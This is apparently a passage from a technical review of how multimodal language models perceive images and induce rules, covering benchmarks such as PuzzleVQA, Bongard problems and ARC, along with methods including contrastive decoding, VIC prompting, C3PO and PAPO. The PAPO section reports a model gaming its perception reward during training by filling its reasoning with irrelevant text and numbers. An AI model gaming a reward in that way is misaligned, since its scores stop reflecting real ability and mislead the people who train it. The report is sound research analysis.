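*PuzzleVQA* (Chia, Toh and colleagues, 2024) measured the two kinds of failure by giving models more and more of the solution. Its puzzles come from templates, so a program could generate a correct explanation for each one. In one template, a hexagon has six coloured parts, with opposite parts the same colour and one colour missing. The models first got only the puzzle, then also a description of the image, then the rule, and finally the reasoning that applies the rule, but not the answer. The table shows average accuracy on puzzles about a single concept, where guessing would score 27.1 per cent.

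| Model | Puzzle only | With description | With rule as well | With deduction as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 46.4% | 70.9% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 39.4% | 72.8% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 34.5% | 43.5% | 55.9% | 80.9% |
| LLaVA-13B | 27.5% | 33.6% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

Chia and colleagues conclude that perception and induction were the main bottlenecks for GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus. For GPT-4V, the description added 24.5 points and the rule another 26.5. However, the description may also help with induction, because a text that lists the six colours in order already narrows the relevant features to colour and position. Misreading alone may therefore account for a smaller share of failures than the first gain suggests.

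The two weaker models instead had trouble applying the rule. Gemini Pro still got 44 per cent of the puzzles wrong when it had both the description and the rule in words. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

Wüst and colleagues also tested perception by giving models both sides' rules for each Bongard problem and asking which rule each drawing fitted. A model passed a problem only if it classified all twelve drawings correctly in at least two of three attempts. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, passed only 30 problems. Wüst and colleagues take this as a sign that perception is a key obstacle.

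That score may understate how well the models perceive the drawings. If a model classifies each drawing correctly 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all twelve right only 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹² = 0.28). The errors are not independent, however, because models fail almost completely on some features. When the rule was the direction in which a spiral turns, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called nearly every spiral clockwise. In another problem, the rule was the position of a small circle relative to a dent in a larger shape, but the models mostly answered according to the circle's position in the frame.

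Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, report accuracy on individual drawings instead. They gave each model the rule and ten correctly sorted drawings, then asked it to classify the remaining two. GPT-4o classified 77.5 per cent correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Claude classified about 97 per cent of drawings correctly when the rule concerned size, but only 74 per cent when it was spatial. Since the models were given the rule, these errors can't come from failing to find it.

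When they weren't given the rule, GPT-4o solved 24 of 99 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44. A model can misread a few examples and still find the rule, so imperfect perception doesn't fully explain why Claude missed more than half the rules.

The models also seem able to think of many correct rules that they fail to select. In another test, Wüst and colleagues asked them to brainstorm possible rules and checked whether the right one was among them. o1 proposed the right rule for 72 problems, although it had solved only 44 by the same two-out-of-three standard. LLaVA-OneVision proposed the right rule for 32 problems and solved 5.

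Conversely, o1 solved 44 problems but passed both of the other tests on only 14 of them. Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models infer a likely rule from the whole set of drawings without checking it against each one. The models could also have memorised some answers, since the problems are more than 50 years old and their solutions are on the web. Langenfeld and colleagues looked for memorisation by swapping the positive and negative examples in their classification test, and accuracy hardly changed. But the models were given the rule in that test, so having memorised it would have helped them little, and the check can't show whether memory helped them state the rules.

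The drawings might also be hard because they look so unlike photographs. To test this, Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, used photographs that express the same concepts as the drawings, such as one line against two. They conclude that the models' poor results come from a general weakness in abstract visual reasoning, not from the style of the drawings. However, photographs contain many details irrelevant to the rule, so a model could fail on the drawings because it misreads lines and on the photographs because there is too much to compare.

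Their methods also show why perception and induction are hard to separate here. In one, the model describes each picture on its own and then looks for the rule in its descriptions. If the pictures on one side have one line and those on the other have two, the model might accurately describe a curve in the centre of the first picture but leave out the number of lines, which it needs to find the rule. In another, the model describes the difference between a picture on the left and one on the right, which makes it more likely to mention the feature that matters.

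### Hidden rules in text

Text puzzles remove the problem of misread pictures. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) used them in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* to argue that reasoning chains themselves can harm induction. They gave eight language models written records of games and asked them to work out the rules. The games were based on chess, poker, dice and blackjack, and each mixed ordinary rules with invented ones. In the chess game, the record lists moves as pairs of squares, such as g14 to f13. An invented rule might let a piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally, so a model can't infer the rule from a single move.

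Most models found more than 90 per cent of the ordinary rules. The four reasoning models did worse than the four non-reasoning models on the invented rules in every game. For one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65 per cent of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25 per cent of the time.

Jin and colleagues explain this with a model of how errors build up. They treat the current guess as a point that should move towards the right answer. At each step, the reasoning model asks itself a smaller question, answers it and adjusts its guess:

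new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise

γ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model adjusts its guess. α, between −1 and 1, is how well the smaller question addresses what is still wrong. With γ at 0.5, a perfectly aimed question (α = 1) halves the error. An irrelevant one (α = 0) leaves the error as it was and adds noise. A misleading one with α at −0.5 multiplies the error by 1.25, and ten of them in a row make it about nine times as large.

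Under the equation, a chain can therefore fail because its questions are bad or because good questions get bad answers. Jin and colleagues add a third cause, stopping at the wrong time. They argue that the expected error falls and then rises as the chain gets longer, so there is one best length.

That curve, which falls and then rises, requires the additional assumption that later steps are worse than earlier ones. If the steps are independent and equally good throughout the chain, the expected squared error after each step is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a fixed amount, so it can't fall and then rise. For example, with γ at 0.5, α at 1 and a noise variance of 1, an expected squared error of 10 falls to 2.75, 0.94 and 0.48, and levels off at 0.33. Later steps could plausibly be worse, perhaps because the model runs out of useful questions, but this would have to be measured.

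Differences in size also complicate the comparison between models. The reasoning models included 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ and the small Grok-3-Mini, while DeepSeek-V3 is many times larger. Size could explain part of the gap, though probably not for o3, the fourth reasoning model. The result also doesn't extend straightforwardly to Bongard problems, since the best model in Wüst and colleagues' study was o1, a reasoning model.

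*Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the slides for a talk on the same study, attributes about 80 per cent of failures to bad answers to the smaller questions. The most common kind is "math overuse", at 60.4 per cent in the dice game and 53.3 per cent in blackjack. The other kinds are generalising from too few examples and inventing rules unsupported by the record. Calling arithmetic a mistake is odd here, because several of the hidden rules in these two games depend on it. In both, for instance, a total that is a prime number wins, so the models may have been right to use arithmetic but chosen the wrong calculation.

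The slides also give three remedies that need no retraining:

- A template makes the model list the relevant cards, pieces or dice, propose rules, and then check them against new cases.
- Worked examples that avoid extrapolating from numbers show the model how to answer the smaller questions.
- A limit of 1,000 tokens stops the chain from running on.

Combining the remedies raised accuracy on the first three invented rules by 20 to 40 per cent in games such as chess and dice, and made the reasoning models more accurate than the others. The combination didn't always beat the best single remedy. The template still makes the models reason, so its success suggests that the harm came from how they reasoned, not from reasoning itself.

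### Grids, text and the models of 2026

Researchers can present some rule puzzles as text or as images. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), for example, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023). In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 400 puzzles from the first version, ARC-AGI-1, with the grids written as text. GPT-4o solved 5.25 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 7 per cent.

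In the text format, each colour becomes a number, so the model gets an exact description of every cell. Even with this input, these two models couldn't find or apply most of the rules. But a model that solved every puzzle as text could still confuse the shapes in a drawing.

A better test of perception gives a model the same puzzles as text and as images. Since the rules are the same, a large gap between formats would point to perception. ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC puzzles, suits such a test. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as counting or completing a shape, and three test grids for each puzzle, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026). An early comparison, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), used only the simplest puzzles for the image version, so its text and image conditions don't match. *Distinguishing Performance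 From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) improves on this by giving o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the same puzzles in both formats, with and without Python.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed examples with game-like environments where a model must discover the rules by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. Astra recorded how each game worked as logical rules in its own shorthand. Access to its earlier work evidently helped it a great deal, and the written rules may be part of the reason.

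For pictures, the newest results come from Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *RuleForge*. They generated over 100,000 problems in Bongard's format, with rules such as "more outlined than filled objects". They gave GPT-6-Sol, a commercial model from 2026, three tasks:

| Task for GPT-6-Sol | Single rules | Combinations of two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule from a list | 68.8% | 84.1% |
| State the rule | 21.3% | 5.3% |
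| Write a program that draws scenes fitting a stated rule | 85.4% | 83.4% |

Like the models on the MM-IQ puzzles, GPT-6-Sol was much better at applying a rule than at finding one. However, the last task uses no images, so it avoids problems with perception. The explanation scores are also uncertain. A small language model marked the explanations by comparing them with the intended rule, and it disagreed with human markers 6 per cent of the time, so a score of 5.3 per cent could be badly wrong. A Bongard problem can also have more than one correct solution, and a marker that looks for the intended rule may reject the others.

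In about a quarter of the single-rule problems where GPT-6-Sol was marked as stating the right rule, it chose a different rule from the list, which also suggests the results are noisy. Either the marker was too generous or the model didn't connect its two answers. The large difference between recognising a rule and stating it remains despite this noise.

### Testing proposed rules with programs

Models often produce the right rule without selecting it, so one remedy is to have them propose several rules and test each one. Langenfeld and colleagues built a system that does this for Bongard problems. A vision-language model proposes twelve rules. Each prompt includes the solutions to three other problems. In half of the prompts, these are the three problems just before the current one, because Bongard ordered the problems to introduce ideas gradually.

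For each proposed rule, the model writes ten Python programs that sort drawings by that rule. Many rules need a number that cannot be guessed. In Problem 11, which contrasts elongated shapes with compact ones, a program can measure how round a shape is but needs a cutoff between the two groups. The model supplies a plausible range for the number, and a search procedure tries 15 values to find the one that sorts the examples best. The system accepts a program if it sorts at least 90 per cent of the examples correctly. If no program passes, the model judges the drawings by ordinary reasoning.

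| Model | Problems solved directly | Problems solved with the system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44 | 51 |

With Claude, the system did better than the average person. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the programs, because the system also proposed twelve rules instead of one and had solutions to other problems in its prompts. A fair control would have the model test the same twelve rules in words.

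In the classification task, when Claude had the rule, adding programs to ordinary reasoning raised its accuracy from 83.5 to 86.5 per cent, while programs alone scored 82.1. Programs did better than ordinary reasoning on spatial rules (79.2 against 74.4 per cent). They did worse on rules about number (75.6 against 87.8), perhaps because each drawing needs its own way of being divided into parts. GPT-4o's programs did worse than its ordinary reasoning, so the method depends on how well a model can write code.

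Testing proposed rules can't help if the right one isn't among them. In problem 75, the rule is that a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc. The models did about as well as people on problems about triangles alone and about concavity alone, but they never proposed the combination.

Whatever its score, a program has an advantage over a rule that a model only states in words, because the program's rule is what sorts the drawings. That step is therefore causally faithful by design, but it doesn't show how the model came up with the rule.

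Similar methods exist for ARC. *ARCANA* (2026) shows a model a picture of the grids and prompts it to compare the pattern with something in the real world, such as one object hiding another. Further prompts turn the analogy into a rule and then into code that produces the answer.

### Leaving the search to a logic program

Langenfeld and colleagues still rely on the vision-language model to think of the rule. Peng and colleagues give that job to inductive logic programming, a family of methods from before language models that searches for rules by formal logic. The search looks for a rule that meets two conditions:

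facts + rule imply every positive example

facts + rule imply no negative example

Two well-known difficulties with the method are that it needs the facts in symbolic form and that the number of possible rules is enormous unless an expert restricts it. In Peng and colleagues' system, ILP-CoT, a vision-language model addresses both by listing facts about each image and proposing some rules. The system keeps only the form of each proposed rule, so a rule whose content is entirely wrong can still narrow the search. For example, if the model proposes that dogs are blue, the logic program searches all rules of the form "some kind of thing has some property" and may find that the cats are yellow.

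If no rule fits all the examples, the system treats some facts as wrong and queries the model about them again, one at a time. This can catch hallucinations, because a false fact will often make every rule fail.

Peng and colleagues tested this on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes that belong to three classes. One class, for example, contains a grey sphere and a red cube. In the training images, misleading features also go with the classes, such as large cubes that are always grey, and the test images remove them. These are the results on the test images:

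| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, direct answer | 51.6% |
| Qwen-7B, similar steps without the logic program | 35.9% |
| Qwen-7B with the logic program | 81.9% |
| NEUMANN, without training its vision component on such scenes | 68.2% |
| NEUMANN, with that training | 97.4% |

Without the logic program, reasoning made Qwen-7B less accurate, and its score was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three equally common classes. Peng and colleagues blame long, over-detailed rules that the model couldn't apply. The logic program raised accuracy by 46 points. But NEUMANN, an earlier system that also combines vision with logic, did much better once its vision component had learned from similar scenes. Better perception evidently still helps a lot even when formal logic finds the rule.

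The choice of logic program also mattered. Peng and colleagues chose Metagol. With Popper instead, accuracy was only 46.7 per cent, and ILASP didn't finish within five minutes. Neither uses the form of a proposed rule as directly as Metagol does.

The logic program made almost no difference on the text version of ARC-AGI-1. Adding it to the other steps helped GPT-4o solve four more puzzles out of 400, Gemini 2.0 Flash five more and Qwen-Max one more. The program may help on images mainly by catching misread facts, and text grids leave little to misread. ARC rules may also be too complicated for the simple forms the system uses. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not propose the right form for complicated rules.

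A third experiment tested learning from contrasting examples, as in Bongard problems. GPT-4o had to infer a person's taste from pictures that the person liked or disliked. When it saw five liked pictures and answered directly, human raters judged 38 per cent of its rules completely correct. Adding five disliked pictures lowered this to 14 per cent, even though they contain useful information. With reasoning steps, the drop was smaller, from 42 to 34 per cent. ILP-CoT reached 63 per cent with all ten pictures, because its logic program must reject any rule that also fits a disliked picture. Reasoning steps helped GPT-4o here, unlike Qwen-7B on CLEVR-Hans, so the harm that Jin and colleagues describe does not occur in every induction task.

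### Training on generated rule puzzles

These remedies all leave the model unchanged, but Xu and colleagues trained four small open models on their generated problems in three stages. The models first learned to choose, explain and check rules and to report facts about the pictures. In the second stage, they also learned to write programs that draw scenes fitting a given rule. In the third, reinforcement learning rewarded programs whose scenes an automatic checker judged to fit the rule, while the models kept practising the first stage's tasks.

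The table compares each model before and after training. "Familiar" problems apply rules from the training set to new pictures, and "new" problems combine two rules in a way the model has not seen.

| Model | Chose rule, familiar | Stated rule, familiar | Chose rule, new | Stated rule, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniLIP-3B | 64.1 → 85.0% | 4.8 → 24.6% | 37.6 → 66.0% | 0.2 → 16.5% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 33.3 → 80.0% | 3.8 → 20.0% | 35.0 → 67.1% | 1.0 → 1.6% |
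| Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.3 → 87.3% | 17.6 → 38.3% | 62.5 → 58.7% | 0.7 → 1.7% |
| Show-o2-1.5B | 25.0 → 81.7% | 3.0 → 22.6% | 25.0 → 42.3% | 6.7 → 1.4% |

All four became much better at choosing familiar rules and beat GPT-6-Sol's 68.8 per cent. But a model that has practised with a fixed set of 62 basic rules can approach a familiar problem by recognising which of them applies. That skill is useful, but it is different from finding a rule that is new to the model.

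The new combinations are a better test, and the results are mixed. Qwen3-VL-4B got worse at choosing the rule, and only UniLIP-3B could state more than 2 per cent of the new rules. These combinations still use familiar parts, so the experiment doesn't test entirely new concepts. Xu and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Learning to write programs seems to have helped UniLIP-3B find new rules. When Xu and colleagues compared mixtures of training tasks, the model stated 16.8 per cent of the new rules after training on both rule-finding and programs, and 8.2 per cent after training on rule-finding alone. On familiar rules, the difference was only one percentage point. Writing a program for two conditions at once may teach a model to keep track of both. Later reinforcement learning improved the programs but barely changed rule-finding.

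Xu and colleagues also asked trained models to infer a rule from the pictures and then write a program from that rule. When the prompt gave the correct rule, 79.4 per cent of the scenes fitted it in familiar problems and 50.1 per cent in new ones. When the models used their own rule, these figures fell to 38.7 and 21.2 per cent.

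## Can training, decoding or prompting keep the reasoning tied to the image?

To keep a model to what the image shows, developers can change how it chooses each word (decoding), the instructions it gets (prompting) or the model itself (training). Decoding and prompting methods work on models that are already trained, but they usually make every answer slower. Training takes more compute at the start, but afterwards the model can answer with no more compute than before.

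### Subtracting what the model expects

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. The model scores every possible next word twice, once with the original image and once with a copy full of random noise. The noisy copy contains little visual evidence, so the second set of scores mostly reflects the language prior. In one example, the image shows a black banana among other fruit, and the model increasingly favours "yellow" and "green" as the researchers add more noise.

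The method then subtracts the second set of scores from the first:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the original image − α × score with the noisy image

Softmax turns the new scores into probabilities as usual. Here is an invented example with two words and α set to 1, the value that Leng and colleagues used:

| Word | Score, original image | Score, noisy image | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
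|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 55% | 17% |
| black | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 45% | 83% |

A word that doesn't depend on the image gets the same score in both runs, so its final score is unchanged. But subtraction can also give an implausible word a high score. If "piano" scored −5 with the original image and −14 with the noisy one, its new score would be 4, the highest of the three. To prevent this, the method excludes every word whose original probability is less than a tenth of the top word's. The cutoff here is 5.5 per cent, so "piano", with a probability of about 0.05 per cent, is excluded.

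On POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 improved from 83.3 to 87.7 per cent when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 79.0 to 80.9 per cent when they were adversarial. The baseline model sampled its words according to their probabilities. When LLaVA always took the most probable word instead, it scored 87.1 per cent on the random version without the method and 88.5 per cent with it. Always taking the most probable word therefore gives most of the improvement without contrasting images.

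The remaining improvement comes entirely from recognising more of the objects that are present, not from hallucinating less. When LLaVA took the most probable word, the method raised the share of present objects it recognised from 76.3 to 84.6 per cent, but it also raised the share of absent objects that LLaVA said were there from 2.1 to 7.6 per cent. The rates for absent objects can be calculated from the reported precision and recall because half of POPE's questions are about absent objects. For InstructBLIP, the method lowered this rate from 17.8 to 10.3 per cent, though again with words drawn at random.

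Leng and colleagues also tested 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. LLaVA-1.5 improved about as much as its smaller version did. InstructBLIP's scores with the method are identical to those of its 7-billion-parameter version on all three kinds of question, so one set is probably a copying error.

Later comparisons are mixed. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares the method with taking the most probable word on four parts of MME, a broad test of perception. For LLaVA-1.5, the colour score rose from 65 to 85 and the object existence score fell from 105 to 100. For MiniGPT-4, the colour score fell from 78 to 65 and the existence score rose from 108 to 125. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding fails to reduce object hallucination.

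Researchers have also varied what they subtract in contrastive decoding. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes one method that leaves out the image and another that adds a deceptive instruction. *Mask What Matters* (2026) aligns the contrast with objects in the image.

The results above come from short answers and descriptions. Judging from the formula, the method should work less well on long reasoning chains, because both runs read the text written so far. If the chain has already put the station clock at 3:50, the run with the noisy image can copy 3:50 from the text. Both runs then score it highly, and the subtraction changes little. The method might prevent a misreading when the model first writes it, but it is unlikely to correct one later. It also runs the model twice for every token, which adds a lot of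 computation over thousands of tokens.

Fang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most methods for reducing hallucination were designed for ordinary vision-language models and didn't account for reasoning chains. Researchers have tried some decoding methods on reasoning models, such as penalising words that no part of the image supports and amplifying selected attention heads.

### Planning before looking

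A prompting method called the Visual Inference Chain (VIC) hides the image at first. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking Before Looking*, divide the work into three steps:

1. A model reads the question without the image and writes a plan. The last line of the plan specifies the format of the answer.
2. The vision-language model gets the image and the plan, but not the question, and writes down what it finds at each step.
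3. The model gets the image, the question and its findings, along with an instruction to reconsider the findings before it answers.

For the station clock, the plan might be to find the clock, read the hour hand, read the minute hand and compare the time with 3:30. A text-only model can write the plan, and plans from GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen-Max worked about as well as those from vision-language models.

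The image is hidden because a familiar-looking picture can trigger a memorised answer. In one case from HallusionBench, the test with edited images, a model told to think step by step mistook the picture for a well-known illusion with circles and reasoned from there. A plan written without the picture can't contain this mistake. The plan also gives the model particular details to inspect, so it has less opportunity to answer from a general impression.

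But a plan written without the image comes entirely from the language prior. A plan for counting a dog's legs might be to check the front pair and then the back pair, which leaves no step for a fifth leg. If the question is about a newspaper that isn't in the picture, the plan will probably start with finding the newspaper. In the second step, the model isn't given the question, so it may leave out a decisive detail that the plan didn't mention. The third step can correct such errors because the model has both the image and the question.

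Some questions also contain no information the planner can use. Zheng and colleagues mention "Is RO greater than 0?", which makes no sense without the graph.

The table compares VIC with a direct answer and with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. SEED-Bench is a general test of image understanding.

| Test | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, step by step | GPT-4o, VIC | Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | Gemini 1.5 Pro, step by step | Gemini 1.5 Pro, VIC |
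|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 67.3% | 68.7% | 74.7% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 55.3% |
| HallusionBench | 62.6% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 61.7% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| POPE, adversarial | 81.1% | 79.3% | 82.7% | 77.9% | 79.3% | 80.3% |
| SEED-Bench | 65.7% | 73.9% | 75.1% | 67.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| MathVista | 59.7% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 55.8% |

Across these tests, VIC beat step-by-step reasoning by an average of 2.6 points for each of the two larger models, and by about 3 points for the smaller GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. On MathVista's mathematical problems, VIC didn't help the two larger models, but it lowered their accuracy by at most a point. All four models date from 2024. OpenAI and Google have not published their sizes, so the results give little evidence of how the benefit changes with size. On Qwen-VL Plus, a medium-sized model, VIC raised some scores and lowered others.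 Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't follow such long instructions.

VIC's gains may come from something other than hiding the image. VIC also uses three requests, while a direct answer needs one, and it separates recording the facts from reasoning about them. That separation also improved accuracy in the puzzles with written, spoken and drawn facts, where the models had all the facts from the start. A fairer comparison would let the planner see the image and leave everything else unchanged.

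### Training on corrected and hallucinated chains

C3PO, the method of Fang and colleagues, changes the model's weights in two stages. The name stands for chain-of-thought compression and contrastive preference optimization.

The first stage, training on shortened chains, slightly reduced most measures of hallucination by itself. The model writes a chain and an answer for each of 20,000 image-question pairs. A separate program, LLMLingua-2, scores every token of the chain by importance, and the researchers keep the top 90 per cent. They then fine-tune the model to produce the shortened chain and its own original answer. Trained models write in a clipped style ("image shows a bright, clear sky with no visible sun").

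The second stage teaches the model to prefer good chains to bad ones. For the good version, the larger model Qwen3-VL-30B gets the image, the question, a reference answer and the model's original chain. It corrects false statements with as few changes as possible, and LLMLingua-2 shortens the result. Fang and colleagues pair each corrected chain with three worse ones:

- The first is the model's normal output.
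- The second is what the model writes when 30 per cent of the image is masked, so that it has to guess.
- The third is what it writes when a misleading prompt tells it to rely on its language prior and add plausible details that the image doesn't support.

The last two supply hallucinations that would be hard to collect otherwise. Training then compares the model with a reference, which is the same model as it was after the first stage. For any text, let

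r(text) = log (probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the reference)

A positive r means that training has made the text more probable. The loss for each pair of chains is

chain loss = −log σ(β × [r(corrected chain) − r(worse chain)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start, both values of r are zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the corrected chain becomes 20 times as probable and the worse one 20 times less probable, the loss falls to about 0.44. Training adds up this loss over the three worse chains.

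The loss depends only on the difference, so the model could lower it by making both chains less probable, as long as the worse one falls further. To prevent this, Fang and colleagues add an anchor, which penalises the model if the corrected text becomes less probable than it was under the reference. They also apply the same comparison to the chain and answer together, with the reference answer on the preferred side:

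total loss = chain loss + λ₁ × loss for chain and answer + λ₂ × anchor loss

They set λ₂ to 1 and chose λ₁ separately for each model, between 0.5 and 2, by comparing benchmark scores. They apparently used two of the tests they report, which may have inflated the gains somewhat.

The table shows the five reasoning models before and after C3PO. The second column gives the share of description sentences that a GPT-4 model judged to contradict human annotations. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy and F1 on adversarial POPE questions.

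| Model | Captions with an invented object | False sentences | AMBER accuracy | POPE accuracy | Absent objects that the model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 → 35.0% | 40.7 → 37.9% | 81.5 → 81.9% | 81.9 → 82.4% | 7.6 → 9.8% |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7 → 35.3% | 30.6 → 26.3% | 82.9 → 84.6% | 84.1 → 85.0% | 3.5 → 5.4% |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0 → 40.0% | 30.6 → 28.1% | 83.3 → 85.0% | 83.5 → 85.2% | 2.8 → 3.4% |
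| MM-R1 | 37.0 → 35.0% | 29.8 → 27.9% | 84.4 → 85.6% | 84.0 → 85.6% | 3.0 → 4.1% |
| ThinkLite | 41.7 → 38.0% | 32.1 → 28.5% | 82.3 → 84.0% | 82.8 → 85.0% | 2.2 → 3.4% |

Scores in the first four columns improved for every model, and C3PO generally did better than two older preference methods, RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO, which Fang and colleagues adapted for comparison. The individual caption results are less certain because they come from 300 photographs. Orsta-R1 wrote 16 fewer captions with an invented object, and R1-Onevision wrote five fewer. The small gains on AMBER are better established because it has over 15,000 questions.

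C3PO's POPE result has the same flaw as the contrastive decoding result on LLaVA. All five models became more likely to confirm objects that weren't in the image, and their accuracy rose because they also recognised more of the objects that were present. C3PO evidently reduces what these models invent unprompted, but it doesn't make them harder to mislead with a question about a plausible object.

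Removing one part of the method at a time from Orsta-R1 gives a hint of why it works:

| Version | Captions with an invented object | False sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 35.3% | 26.3% |
| Without the masked images and misleading prompts | 37.0% | 28.4% |
| Without the chain loss | 37.3% | 28.8% |
| Without the loss for chain and answer | 39.7% | 29.4% |
| First stage only | 39.7% | 29.2% |

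Without the loss for chain and answer, the second stage brought no improvement over the first. Fang and colleagues had based the method on the correlation between errors in the chain and errors in the answer. But training this model to prefer better chains did not by itself improve its answers, so training apparently has to address the answer too.

They also offer a theoretical justification, based on an idea called the information bottleneck. A good chain should contain little about the input except what helps with the answer, which means a low value of

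I(input; chain) − λ × I(correct answer; chain)

I again stands for mutual information. Fang and colleagues prove that both stages reduce this quantity, but they assume in the first proof that the deleted words carry no further information about the answer, and in the second that the corrected chains carry more. Both assumptions are plausible, but they contain most of what the proofs are meant to show.

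C3PO adds no computation when a model answers a question. Training used four graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each, and the larger model also had to correct 20,000 chains. The effect on reasoning is less clear. Orsta-R1 roughly kept or improved its scores on two general benchmarks, MME and MMBench, but none of the tests focuses on multi-step mathematics, the main purpose of several of these models. All five models have about 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether larger ones would benefit. A larger model would also need a corrector that makes fewer mistakes than the model itself, and Fang and colleagues report that even Qwen3-VL-30B failed on some chains.

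### Rewarding dependence on the image

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the final answer, and examined 200 of the model's errors by hand. They attributed 67 per cent to mistakes in perception, such as attaching a label to the wrong side of a shape.

Their method, PAPO, adds a reward for depending on the image. After the model has written a chain, the training program blacks out a random 60 per cent of the image and calculates how probable the same text would have been:

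ratio = probability of the text with the full image ÷ probability of the text with the masked image

perception term = ratio − log(ratio) − 1

If masking makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the term is 0. A ratio of 2 gives 0.31 and a ratio of 10 gives 6.7. Training aims to increase the reward for correct answers plus 0.01 or 0.02 times this term. Two methods from 2026, Remember-R1 and V-STAR, have the same aim but reward attention to the image. PAPO measures whether the image changes what the model is likely to write, so it avoids the doubts about whether attention reflects the image's influence on the output.

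However, the perception term doesn't check whether the text is true. It is positive even when the full image makes the text less probable (a ratio of 0.5 gives 0.19). A model can therefore increase the term without perceiving the image any better, and this happened in training. When the term's weight was 0.02, the 7-billion-parameter model began to fill its reasoning with irrelevant text and numbers. At 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 34.4 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent under ordinary GRPO. Wang and colleagues prevented most of these collapses by also penalising the model's uncertainty about the next token, with both the full and the masked image.

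They report relative improvements of 4.4 to 17.5 per cent. The gain depends heavily on the baseline, as these average accuracies show. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and GRPO's reference penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

| Model | Training | Without the perception term | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO without the reference penalty | 50.2% | 53.2% |
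| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO without the reference penalty | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO with a penalty on uncertainty | 62.3% | 63.2% |

The 17.5 per cent gain comes from the comparison with DAPO, where the baseline model collapsed during training. PAPO's advantage shrinks to 0.9 points when the baseline is given its own penalty on uncertainty. Removing the reference penalty from GRPO brings the 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.2 points of PAPO. More than half of PAPO's gain over ordinary GRPO at that size comes from a single counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8 per cent. PAPO improved the smaller models more reliably.

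Wang and colleagues tested PAPO on 60 questions that the GRPO model had got wrong because it misperceived the image. PAPO answered 41 per cent correctly, misperceived the image in 24 per cent and made a different kind of error in 25 per cent. Some of the corrections may be due to chance, because the models sample their words at random and the GRPO model would probably also have got some of these questions right on a second attempt.

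PAPO doesn't appear to harm reasoning from text. On text-only questions with an image of pure noise attached, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.6 per cent with PAPO and 50.8 per cent with GRPO. The calculation with the masked image adds computation during training but not when the model answers. Wang and colleagues did not test models above 7 billion parameters, but among the sizes they tested, larger models collapsed more easily under the same settings, so the method may need more careful tuning as models grow.

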